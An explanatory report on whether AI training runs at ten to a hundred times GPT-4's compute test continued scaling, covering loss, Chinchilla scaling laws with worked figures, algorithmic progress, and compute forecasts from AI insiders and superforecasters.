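# Returns from the next generation of large training runs as a test of continued scaling

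## What is a large training run, and what would its results test?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next. A training run is the long computation that creates such a model. For years, companies used more and more computation to train each new model, and the models got visibly better. Forecasters who expect AI to match human experts within a few years have mostly assumed that this trend would continue. Those who expect it to take decades have doubted that assumption, or doubted that the trend reveals much about when AI will match experts. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, became the usual point of comparison, and people on both sides came to treat runs at ten to a hundred times its scale as a test of the trend.

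### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Next-token prediction means giving a probability to every token that could follow a stretch of text. Suppose the text comes from a shop's billing program and breaks off at `total = price *`. A model might give `quantity` a probability of 30 per cent and `rate` 10 per cent, and spread the rest over many thousands of other tokens.

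Pretraining repeats this exercise over a very large body of text. The developer starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model), then has the model predict each token from the ones before it, scores the predictions, and adjusts the weights to make the true text more likely (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). If the billing program continues with `quantity`, the adjustment makes `quantity` a little more probable after similar lines.

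The model produced by pretraining is called the base model. It can finish a line of code, but it is not yet an assistant. Given the request "write a function that applies a discount", a base model may produce another request like it, because in lists of programming exercises, one exercise usually follows another.

Post-training covers all the training that comes afterwards. In instruction tuning, for instance, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies, and the request for a discount function then yields a discount function. This used to be cheap. Until about September 2024 most language models had a hundred times more computation in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research group that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres.)

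Reasoning RL (reinforcement learning for reasoning) is a newer kind of post-training. The developer sets a problem with a checkable answer, such as a billing function that must pass a set of automatic tests. The model writes out its reasoning and then the code, and training reinforces reasoning that ended in passing code. A model trained this way, called a reasoning model, works through a problem at length before answering. Before completing `total = price *`, for example, it may consider what happens when a customer returns an item.

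Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes to a model's final ability. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. If he is right, a better base model improves everything built on it, and the size of pretraining runs deserves the attention forecasters have given it.

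### Ten and a hundred times GPT-4

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP in a model's final training run. It leaves out the large amount of compute used in earlier experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final runs, at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Any single run in that period cost far less.

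The definition is also imprecise. When a developer uses a big model to write training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the big one. Most of the predictions used training compute, but the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI timelines, wrote in August 2026 that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught".

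Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI never published a figure, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the hardware and the length of the run, and marks it as low-precision. From here on, "a large run" means one that uses at least ten times as much compute.

To convert FLOP into chips and dollars, we assume that the run uses H100s, the Nvidia chips that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. We also assume that training achieves 40 per cent of that, that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, and that the run lasts 95 days, about as long as GPT-4's.

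| | GPT-4's compute | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| H100 chips for a 95-day run | 6,400 | 64,000 | 640,000 |
| Rental cost | $29 million | $290 million | $2.9 billion |
| Time at the largest data centre of December 2025 | 1.3 days | 13 days | 4.3 months |

The tenfold column is close to what OpenAI seems to have used for GPT-4.5, its flagship model of early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. xAI's Grok-3, also from early 2025, is a clearer case of a large run. It used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 22 times as much as GPT-4.

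The bottom row of the table is based on *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), which calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month. Lee expected a sister site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would take about two weeks. These figures are for many separate runs side by side. Using a whole site for one run is harder, so the times in the table are somewhat optimistic.

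OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation up to GPT-4, but not with GPT-5. By that earlier standard, a hundredfold increase is a full generation and a tenfold increase is half of one, because two tenfold increases multiply to a hundredfold increase.

### What loss measures

Developers judge a base model first of all by its loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy: the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token and invent some probabilities:

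| Actual next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The right-hand column adds up to 10.13, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.53. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If a better model doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and changes nothing else, the loss drops to 2.36. Even a fall of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a rise of about 10 per cent in the typical probability of each correct token.

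Loss also measures compression. With base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, the total loss on the same four words is 14.6 bits. Greene shows that anyone with the model would need at least that many bits to store the sentence without losing information. This is why Pachocki can describe a predictor and a compressor as the same thing.

Developers compute loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that the model cannot score well by memorizing it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use OpenAI's figures for 13 base models, all scored on one fixed set of the company's own code. The fixed set matters because loss depends on the text being scored. Loss also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, and for both reasons Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns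 against comparing scores across model families.

Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that link compute to results, predict this quantity. They do not directly predict whether a model can repair the billing program. Researchers measure that kind of ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, or with composites such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. The returns to a larger run can mean improvement in either the quantity that scaling laws predict or the ability that benchmarks measure, and a good deal of the disagreement about returns comes from people switching between these meanings.

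### Two camps, about twenty years apart

Insiders (researchers and leaders at AI companies, and the forecasters close to them) tend to expect transformative AI soon, and generalist forecasters, who have predicted well across many subjects, tend to expect it later.

On the insiders' side, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. On the other side are superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting. Their median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026.

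The two forecasts answer slightly different questions. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar, an AI better than top experts at virtually everything, but still forecast the earlier date. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could make its date later than AGI's actual arrival. Its median of 2047 also assumes that this agreement comes before 2100, which the typical superforecaster gave an 80 per cent chance. The panel answered half a year before Lifland and colleagues published, and some members may have changed their forecasts since.

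The AI experts in the same survey had a median of 2050, slightly later than the superforecasters, so the split isn't between people who know AI and people who don't. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus fall in between. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, they gave even odds of AGI by 2033, using a different definition of AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about benchmark scores and revenue. He found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted progress only a little faster than occurred. However, 18 months is a short record on which to judge a forecast about 2047.

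### The logic of the test

The argument that makes a large run informative goes in three steps.

1. Short timelines lean on scaling. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a widely read case for taking early dates seriously, rests on the claim that the drivers of recent progress, growing computing power among them, will continue until at least 2028. The AI Futures Project builds the dependence into its model, in which every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI points.
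2. Scaling predicts gains from larger runs. If each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount, then a run at ten times GPT-4's compute should produce a model one such step better, and a run at a hundred times a model two steps better. Improvements in method and data since 2023 should come on top.
3. A large run without those gains therefore counts against short timelines. It does not refute them, but people with early dates had less reason than people with late ones to expect such a result.

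A disappointing run would remove one argument for short timelines to human-level AI, but a successful run would still be compatible with many long ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people with shorter timelines tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. It also pointed out that someone can have a long timeline without expecting slow gains, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the distance to human-level AI. Its example is Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. A run that raised every benchmark on schedule would give Erdil little reason to change his view.

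A disappointing result can also mislead, because the chain from scaling to timelines can break in three places.

The run may have been smaller than people believed. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and when they disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has often estimated it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is a large error when the question is whether a run used ten times GPT-4's compute or only four times. A worse problem is that the method is circular. It would mistake a large run with poor results for a small run with ordinary results, so its estimates cannot serve as evidence about returns. Epoch AI used this method for one of its GPT-4.5 estimates.

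People may have measured the wrong thing. Loss can fall as predicted while performance on the tasks users try stays about the same, and better post-training can improve that performance even when the base model hasn't improved. Benchmark scores can also mislead. A run that raised the score on a hard benchmark from 2 to 4 per cent would have looked like a failure to nearly everybody, but if progress is steadily exponential, that step is as large as one from 10 to 20 per cent, which Todd admits to having been slow to appreciate.

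Progress may instead have moved to another stage of training. A company that gets more from an extra dollar of reasoning RL than from an extra dollar of pretraining will spend it on reasoning RL, so its best model may not be its largest. By 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by a panel of scientists, described improvements as increasingly centred on post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. In this case, the first step of the argument fails. Todd's case for AGI by 2030, written for 80,000 Hours, named four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer when they answer, and the software that turns them into agents. Someone who rules out pretraining can still expect AGI early if the other three keep producing gains on a base model that has stopped improving.

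## What do scaling laws predict for ten or a hundred times GPT-4's compute?

Researchers fit scaling laws to the results of many small training runs, then extrapolate to larger ones. This gives a numerical estimate of how much better a large run should be, without which it is hard to say whether the run fell short. The best-known formulas come from two papers, published in 2020 and 2022. AI companies have since fitted their own but rarely publish them, so the two older laws remain the easiest way to estimate the expected gain.

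### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (another name for a model's weights). Loss followed a power law, meaning that each multiplication of compute by a given factor cut the loss by the same fraction:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and how text is split into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. It can't hold forever, because the formula's loss approaches zero as compute grows, and no predictor can reach zero loss on real text, which could often have continued in several ways. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve would eventually have to flatten, though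 they saw no sign of it.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. The 2020 advice was to spend most of it on size, with 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens for ten times the compute. After training over 400 models, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally, each by a little over three times in this case. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0.

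Their formula has separate terms for size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size. A sets how large this penalty is, and α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same parts.

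The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which is the only part a larger run can remove. Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, because for each token, training does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

### The worked example

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP fixes the product of N and D at 3.5 × 10²⁴. For that product, loss is lowest at about 163 billion parameters (N) and 21 trillion tokens (D). Putting these into the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.063 + 0.076, or 1.83.

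If the developer keeps choosing the best pair as compute grows, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^−0.154, where 0.154 is αβ/(α + β). Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 0.70, and a hundred times by 0.49.

| | GPT-4's compute | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters | 163 billion | 460 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Best number of tokens | 21 trillion | 76 trillion | 268 trillion |
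| Reducible loss | 0.139 | 0.097 | 0.068 |
| Fall in reducible loss | – | 30% | 51% |
| Predicted loss | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.76 |

These figures are for a hypothetical model with Chinchilla's design and kind of training text, so they are not estimates of GPT-4's actual loss. The predicted falls in loss are much smaller than the 2020 law's 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute, mainly because the newer formula includes a minimum loss, and a model with GPT-4's compute is already close to it. Ten times the compute makes the typical correct token about 4 per cent more likely, and a hundred times makes it about 7 per cent more likely.

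The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours in a published chart, and found that the formula with those constants fitted them badly. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and its fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. The corrected constants give a floor of 1.82 and predicted losses of 1.90 at GPT-4's compute, 1.87 at ten times that and 1.85 at a hundred times. A tenfold run now removes 34 per cent of the reducible loss and a hundredfold run 56 per cent, both more than before. But there is less reducible loss to remove, so the gain from a tenfold run drops from 0.041 to 0.028.

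*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refit the law again, using 217 of the smaller runs, and put the floor at about 1.91, which is higher than the loss the original constants predict for GPT-4's compute. The three estimates of the floor span a range about five times as wide as the gain expected from a tenfold run, so the predictions are too uncertain to judge any real model by their second decimal place. The predicted proportional fall in reducible loss varies less between fits. It is roughly a third for ten times the compute and a half or somewhat more for a hundred.

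Even that is a long extrapolation. The largest fixed compute budget that Hoffmann and colleagues explored was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Chinchilla itself used 5.76 × 10²³. A run at a hundred times GPT-4's compute would use about 3,600 times as much as Chinchilla and 700,000 times as much as the largest of those budgets. None of their runs repeated text, and a developer who can't find 268 trillion fresh tokens would be training outside the conditions under which the formula was fitted. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a "local empirical model" because its slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

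### Diminishing returns, and whether they are worth paying for

The table shows that the predicted gain shrinks with each tenfold increase in compute. Going from GPT-4's compute to ten times as much lowers the predicted loss by 0.041. The next tenfold increase, to a hundred times GPT-4's compute, lowers it by another 0.029 but takes ten times as many additional FLOP, so each additional FLOP reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much on average.

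Economists call this diminishing returns, and the phrase caused some confusion in November 2024, when press reports said that new models had fallen short of their makers' hopes. The economist Scott Sumner took the reports as a sign that language models were running into diminishing returns to data. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, replied in the comments under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that this had been true from the start. Developers had measured how fast returns diminish and were using those measurements to plan their models. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, on Gwern's website, uses the phrase more strictly to mean results worse than the known power laws predict.

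By that standard, a disappointing model counts against the scaling law only if it trained normally, at the intended scale, and still predicted text worse than the curve implies. Most disappointments prove little, because the run might have broken down, as Gwern pointed out, or been too small, or the model might have predicted text well and disappointed only on benchmarks.

Gwern also said that subtle gains would be no surprise if the new model had only ten times GPT-4's compute. The formula supports this. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each used roughly 70 times as much compute as the one before. With the published Chinchilla constants, the best possible models at those budgets would have losses of 2.21, 1.96 and 1.83. Ten times GPT-4's compute would lower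 the loss by another 0.04, about a third of the drop between GPT-3's budget and GPT-4's. The corrected constants give nearly the same fraction.

Ord concludes that these scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed rises with the twentieth power of accuracy, whereas computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they consider tractable.

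The factor of a million comes from halving the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Halving only the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute with the published Chinchilla constants, and about 50 times with the corrected ones. If renting GPT-4's compute costs $29 million, 90 times as much compute would cost $2.6 billion, and the next halving would cost 90 times that.

Ord accepts that the spending may still make sense. A model's value could rise much faster than its loss falls, particularly if models begin to replace human labour or improve themselves, and the income from one model could pay for the next. This does not really conflict with Gwern, who was asking whether a run's results match the scaling curve. Forecasters who rely on continued scaling need the curve to hold and somebody to keep paying for larger runs.

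### From loss to tasks

Because loss is an average, very different changes in a model can produce the same fall. The predicted fall of 0.041 could come from making every correct token 4 per cent more likely, which few users would notice. It could also come entirely from one token in a hundred, if the probability of each of those tokens rose about sixtyfold, for example from 1.5 per cent to over 90 per cent. If those tokens were the operators in a billing program, the model would now choose the right operator most of the time, where before it almost always chose the wrong one.

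Long tasks also produce thresholds. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes 13 per cent of such jobs, and one that does so 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent. But scores on a benchmark about facts missing from the training text may not improve at all with more compute.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that averages over many domains follow smooth curves, but that individual tasks vary. Some improve steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse. A neural network trained to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens outperformed the usual method, which starts from the average loss, by 44 per cent across 66 tasks. Averaging the token losses evidently discards some of the information needed to forecast task scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*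 (2025) finds that average loss tracks task performance surprisingly well, but that the relationship is "far from absolute" and the straight-line fits that would make extrapolation easy hold for only some tasks.

Other researchers have had more success, at least over smaller increases in compute. Most forecasts of benchmark scores first predict a stand-in, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and then convert it into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the stand-in and fits accuracy directly to training FLOP. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead such fits can be used to forecast a model's rate of correct answers from models trained with less compute. For the models and benchmark in that test, the forecasts were useful when the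 largest of those models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. A run at ten times GPT-4's compute is well within that hundredfold range of GPT-4, and a run at a hundred times is at its limit.

Post-training makes forecasts of this kind less reliable because it can change benchmark scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. Developers can avoid the problem by looking at loss. Pachocki wants them to adopt it as a shared measure of progress. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Outsiders who can't see the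 loss do better with a composite of many benchmarks than with any single one, because scores scale smoothly when averaged over many tasks.

### Better methods, and why some need scale

The worked example holds the method fixed, but developers change their methods often. Chinchilla beat Gopher without any extra compute. Researchers express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss, its gain is three. Multiplying the actual compute by the gain gives the effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed.

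*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 230 published models and estimated a total gain from algorithmic progress of roughly 20,000-fold over about a decade, or nearly threefold a year. It treated progress as a function of time, as though each year's new ideas helped every developer equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the ideas responsible by removing the newer components from a small modern transformer (the type of network behind GPT-4 and its competitors). Most components contributed less than a factor of two, and all of them together contributed less than a factor of ten.

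The missing gains seemed to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower level that requires larger runs. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated that switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and adopting Chinchilla's balance of model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

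A scale-dependent method saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. It might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who adopted it early and then scaled up would record a larger gain each year without finding any new methods.

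The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' projection, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs. The same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so their growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

The transformer appears to have improved the scaling exponent, which qualifies the claim in Ord's essay that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor each year but leaves the poor exponent unchanged. The same experiments support his claim within the transformer era, because removing the components introduced since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

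Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, takes this finding seriously in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* but objects that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest extrapolations cover five orders of magnitude. Ho also points to better data as a possible rival explanation. Better data would more easily explain why models improved in the year before the essay appeared, when training compute grew little.

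Patel and Han (2026) tested that explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained public model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years and compared the results on easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better designs a factor of 3.7. This is compatible with the LSTM comparison, which left out data selection. However, the largest of these runs was about two million times smaller than GPT-4's. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models. They think better designs matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, which an experiment with small models would miss.

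The results of a large run are hard to interpret because compute and methods improve together. Suppose a company releases a model with ten times GPT-4's compute two years after GPT-4. If methods improve threefold a year, they multiply effective compute by another nine, to 90 times GPT-4's, and the law predicts nearly the full gain in the table's hundredfold column. But when post-training is included, Ho's best guess is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Over two years, that interval puts the model's effective compute anywhere between 40 and 25,000 times GPT-4's, a range so wide that almost any result could be read as on trend.

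Trends by calendar date have the same weakness. Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but the trend alone can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Davidson describes a comparison that could separate them, in which a company trains a model with its 2026 method but only its 2025 amount of compute, then measures how much compute the 2025 method needs to match it. In his hypothetical example, this comparison gives a gain of 2.5x, while the usual calculation using the full-size 2026 model gives a little over 3x. He has asked AI companies to publish the data.

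## What did insiders and sceptics expect before the results came in?

Between 2022 and 2025, insiders and sceptics made many predictions about the models that would follow GPT-4. Some were about how much compute somebody would pay to use in a single run, and by when. A few were about loss, and the rest were about usefulness, meaning what the new models would be able to do. A prediction about compute can come true without showing anything about returns, since a company can pay for a huge run and get little from it. A prediction about usefulness bears on returns only if it specifies an amount of compute and a way to measure the result. Most public predictions were about usefulness and specified neither.

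### Compute: who would pay for a large run, and when

Insiders expected large runs soon. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. In the first, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he thought it very likely that by the end of 2027 some company would have a cluster big enough for a hundred times GPT-4's compute, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He also thought a cluster for a thousand times GPT-4's compute was plausible, at $100 billion or more. The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that models costing about $1 billion were already in training, and that runs of $10 billion or even $100 billion would follow between 2025 and 2027. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had been vaguer a few weeks earlier, comparing the supercomputers behind GPT-3 and GPT-4 to a shark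 and an orca, and the newest one to a whale.

The AI Futures Project offered the most exact schedule in April 2025, as part of a scenario called *AI 2027*. In the scenario a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a series of models named Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, gave each a date and a size:

| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's |
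|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10²⁷ | 48 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 190 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 950 |

Dean's forecast would be wrong if no company reached the stated compute by the stated month. He called his forecast of chip production informed, but described the part about how a company would divide its compute as "a best guess not an informed forecast".

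Dean expected pretraining's share of the compute used in training runs to fall from 60 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2026 and 5 per cent by late 2027. If Agent-2 followed the 2026 average, its pretraining would use about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 380 times GPT-4's total. After that he expected no large pretraining runs, because the company would keep post-training the big model it already had. By its last year, *AI 2027* relies almost entirely on reinforcement learning and automated research for further progress, though it is often read as a bet on scale.

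Other forecasts covered only the number of large models or when one would pass a compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI extrapolated to about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, counting Grok-3 as the first. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether anyone would use 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The answer depends on developers' disclosures or, without those, on Epoch AI's estimates, which can miss a large run with poor results.

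The generalist forecasters expected far less spending. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on global risks argued in teams and then made forecasts. They were asked how much the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra had forecast that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, though she became less confident of this after technology shares fell in 2022.

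The superforecasters' answers can be combined to estimate when the first large run, at ten times GPT-4's compute, would happen. At $2 an hour for an H100, $35 million buys about 1.2 times GPT-4's compute. Hadshar calculates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that their median forecasts also implied that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years and the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years. Together, these figures put the first large run in about 2033. xAI released Grok-3, trained with an estimated 22 times GPT-4's compute, in February 2025. The 2033 date is rough, because no one in the tournament made this combined forecast and the price question was about the retail price of chips, but only a very large adjustment would move it to 2025.

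The sceptical forecasters' written reasons were mostly about money and data. One team wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure". Another suggested that the recent spending might have been researchers showing off, and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. A third expected that GPT-4 "will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", because there would be too little text to train a bigger model. GPT-4 in fact used about 36 times Chinchilla's compute. Other forecasters pointed to competition between rich companies, which turned out to predict the outcome better.

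By late 2025 this disagreement had largely disappeared. The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025 it asked how much power the world's very large data centres would be able to draw by 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 92 gigawatts from experts and 86 from superforecasters, a difference too small to be statistically meaningful. Data centres also serve users, so this isn't a forecast of training compute. But the superforecasters evidently no longer expected funding to run out, so any who still had long timelines needed another reason for them.

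### Loss: the measurable quantity that few people forecast

None of the well-known public predictions gave a figure for loss, although companies knew how to forecast it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Companies did not publish such forecasts for the next generation.

Aschenbrenner came closest to stating the inputs behind a forecast. He predicted that effective compute would grow roughly 100,000-fold over GPT-4 by the end of 2027, within a range of 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold, and inferred "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized qualitative jump" from this growth. He thought a hundredfold increase in physical compute was very likely. Combined with a hundredfold gain from better methods, that gives only a 10,000-fold increase, so his 100,000-fold forecast also requires a cluster costing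 close to $100 billion.

The published Chinchilla formula predicts that that 100,000-fold jump in effective compute from GPT-4's level would lower the loss by about 0.12. Going from GPT-2's compute to GPT-4's lowered the predicted loss by 0.38, even without counting better methods. Equal jumps in effective compute therefore don't produce equal falls in loss. Aschenbrenner assumed that each tenfold increase in effective compute yields roughly the same gain in ability, however little the loss falls. This had been roughly true up to GPT-4, and he acknowledged that the extrapolation was rough and qualitative, but no scaling law for loss supports it or rules it out.

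In July 2024, Kevin Scott said on a podcast that "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale-up". This was false in the economist's sense, since marginal returns had always been diminishing. He presumably meant that new models were still improving as much as the trend implied. He also said that people only get to sample the scaling curve every couple of years, because it takes that long to build a supercomputer and train a model on it. That is why so much came to depend on one or two runs.

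Some forecasters deliberately avoided using loss to measure performance. To compare the effective compute of an earlier and a later model in *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to decide when models built with different methods count as performing equally well. Earlier work had used text prediction. METR rejected this because it misses improvements from post-training, including reasoning models, and instead imagined a panel of experts judging the models. This better matches what people care about, but the panel is hypothetical, so nobody can look up its verdict.

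The sceptics' most specific argument about the scaling curve was that training text would run out. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start another company, told the NeurIPS conference that December that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. A month earlier, the press had reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had disappointed some of the people working on it.

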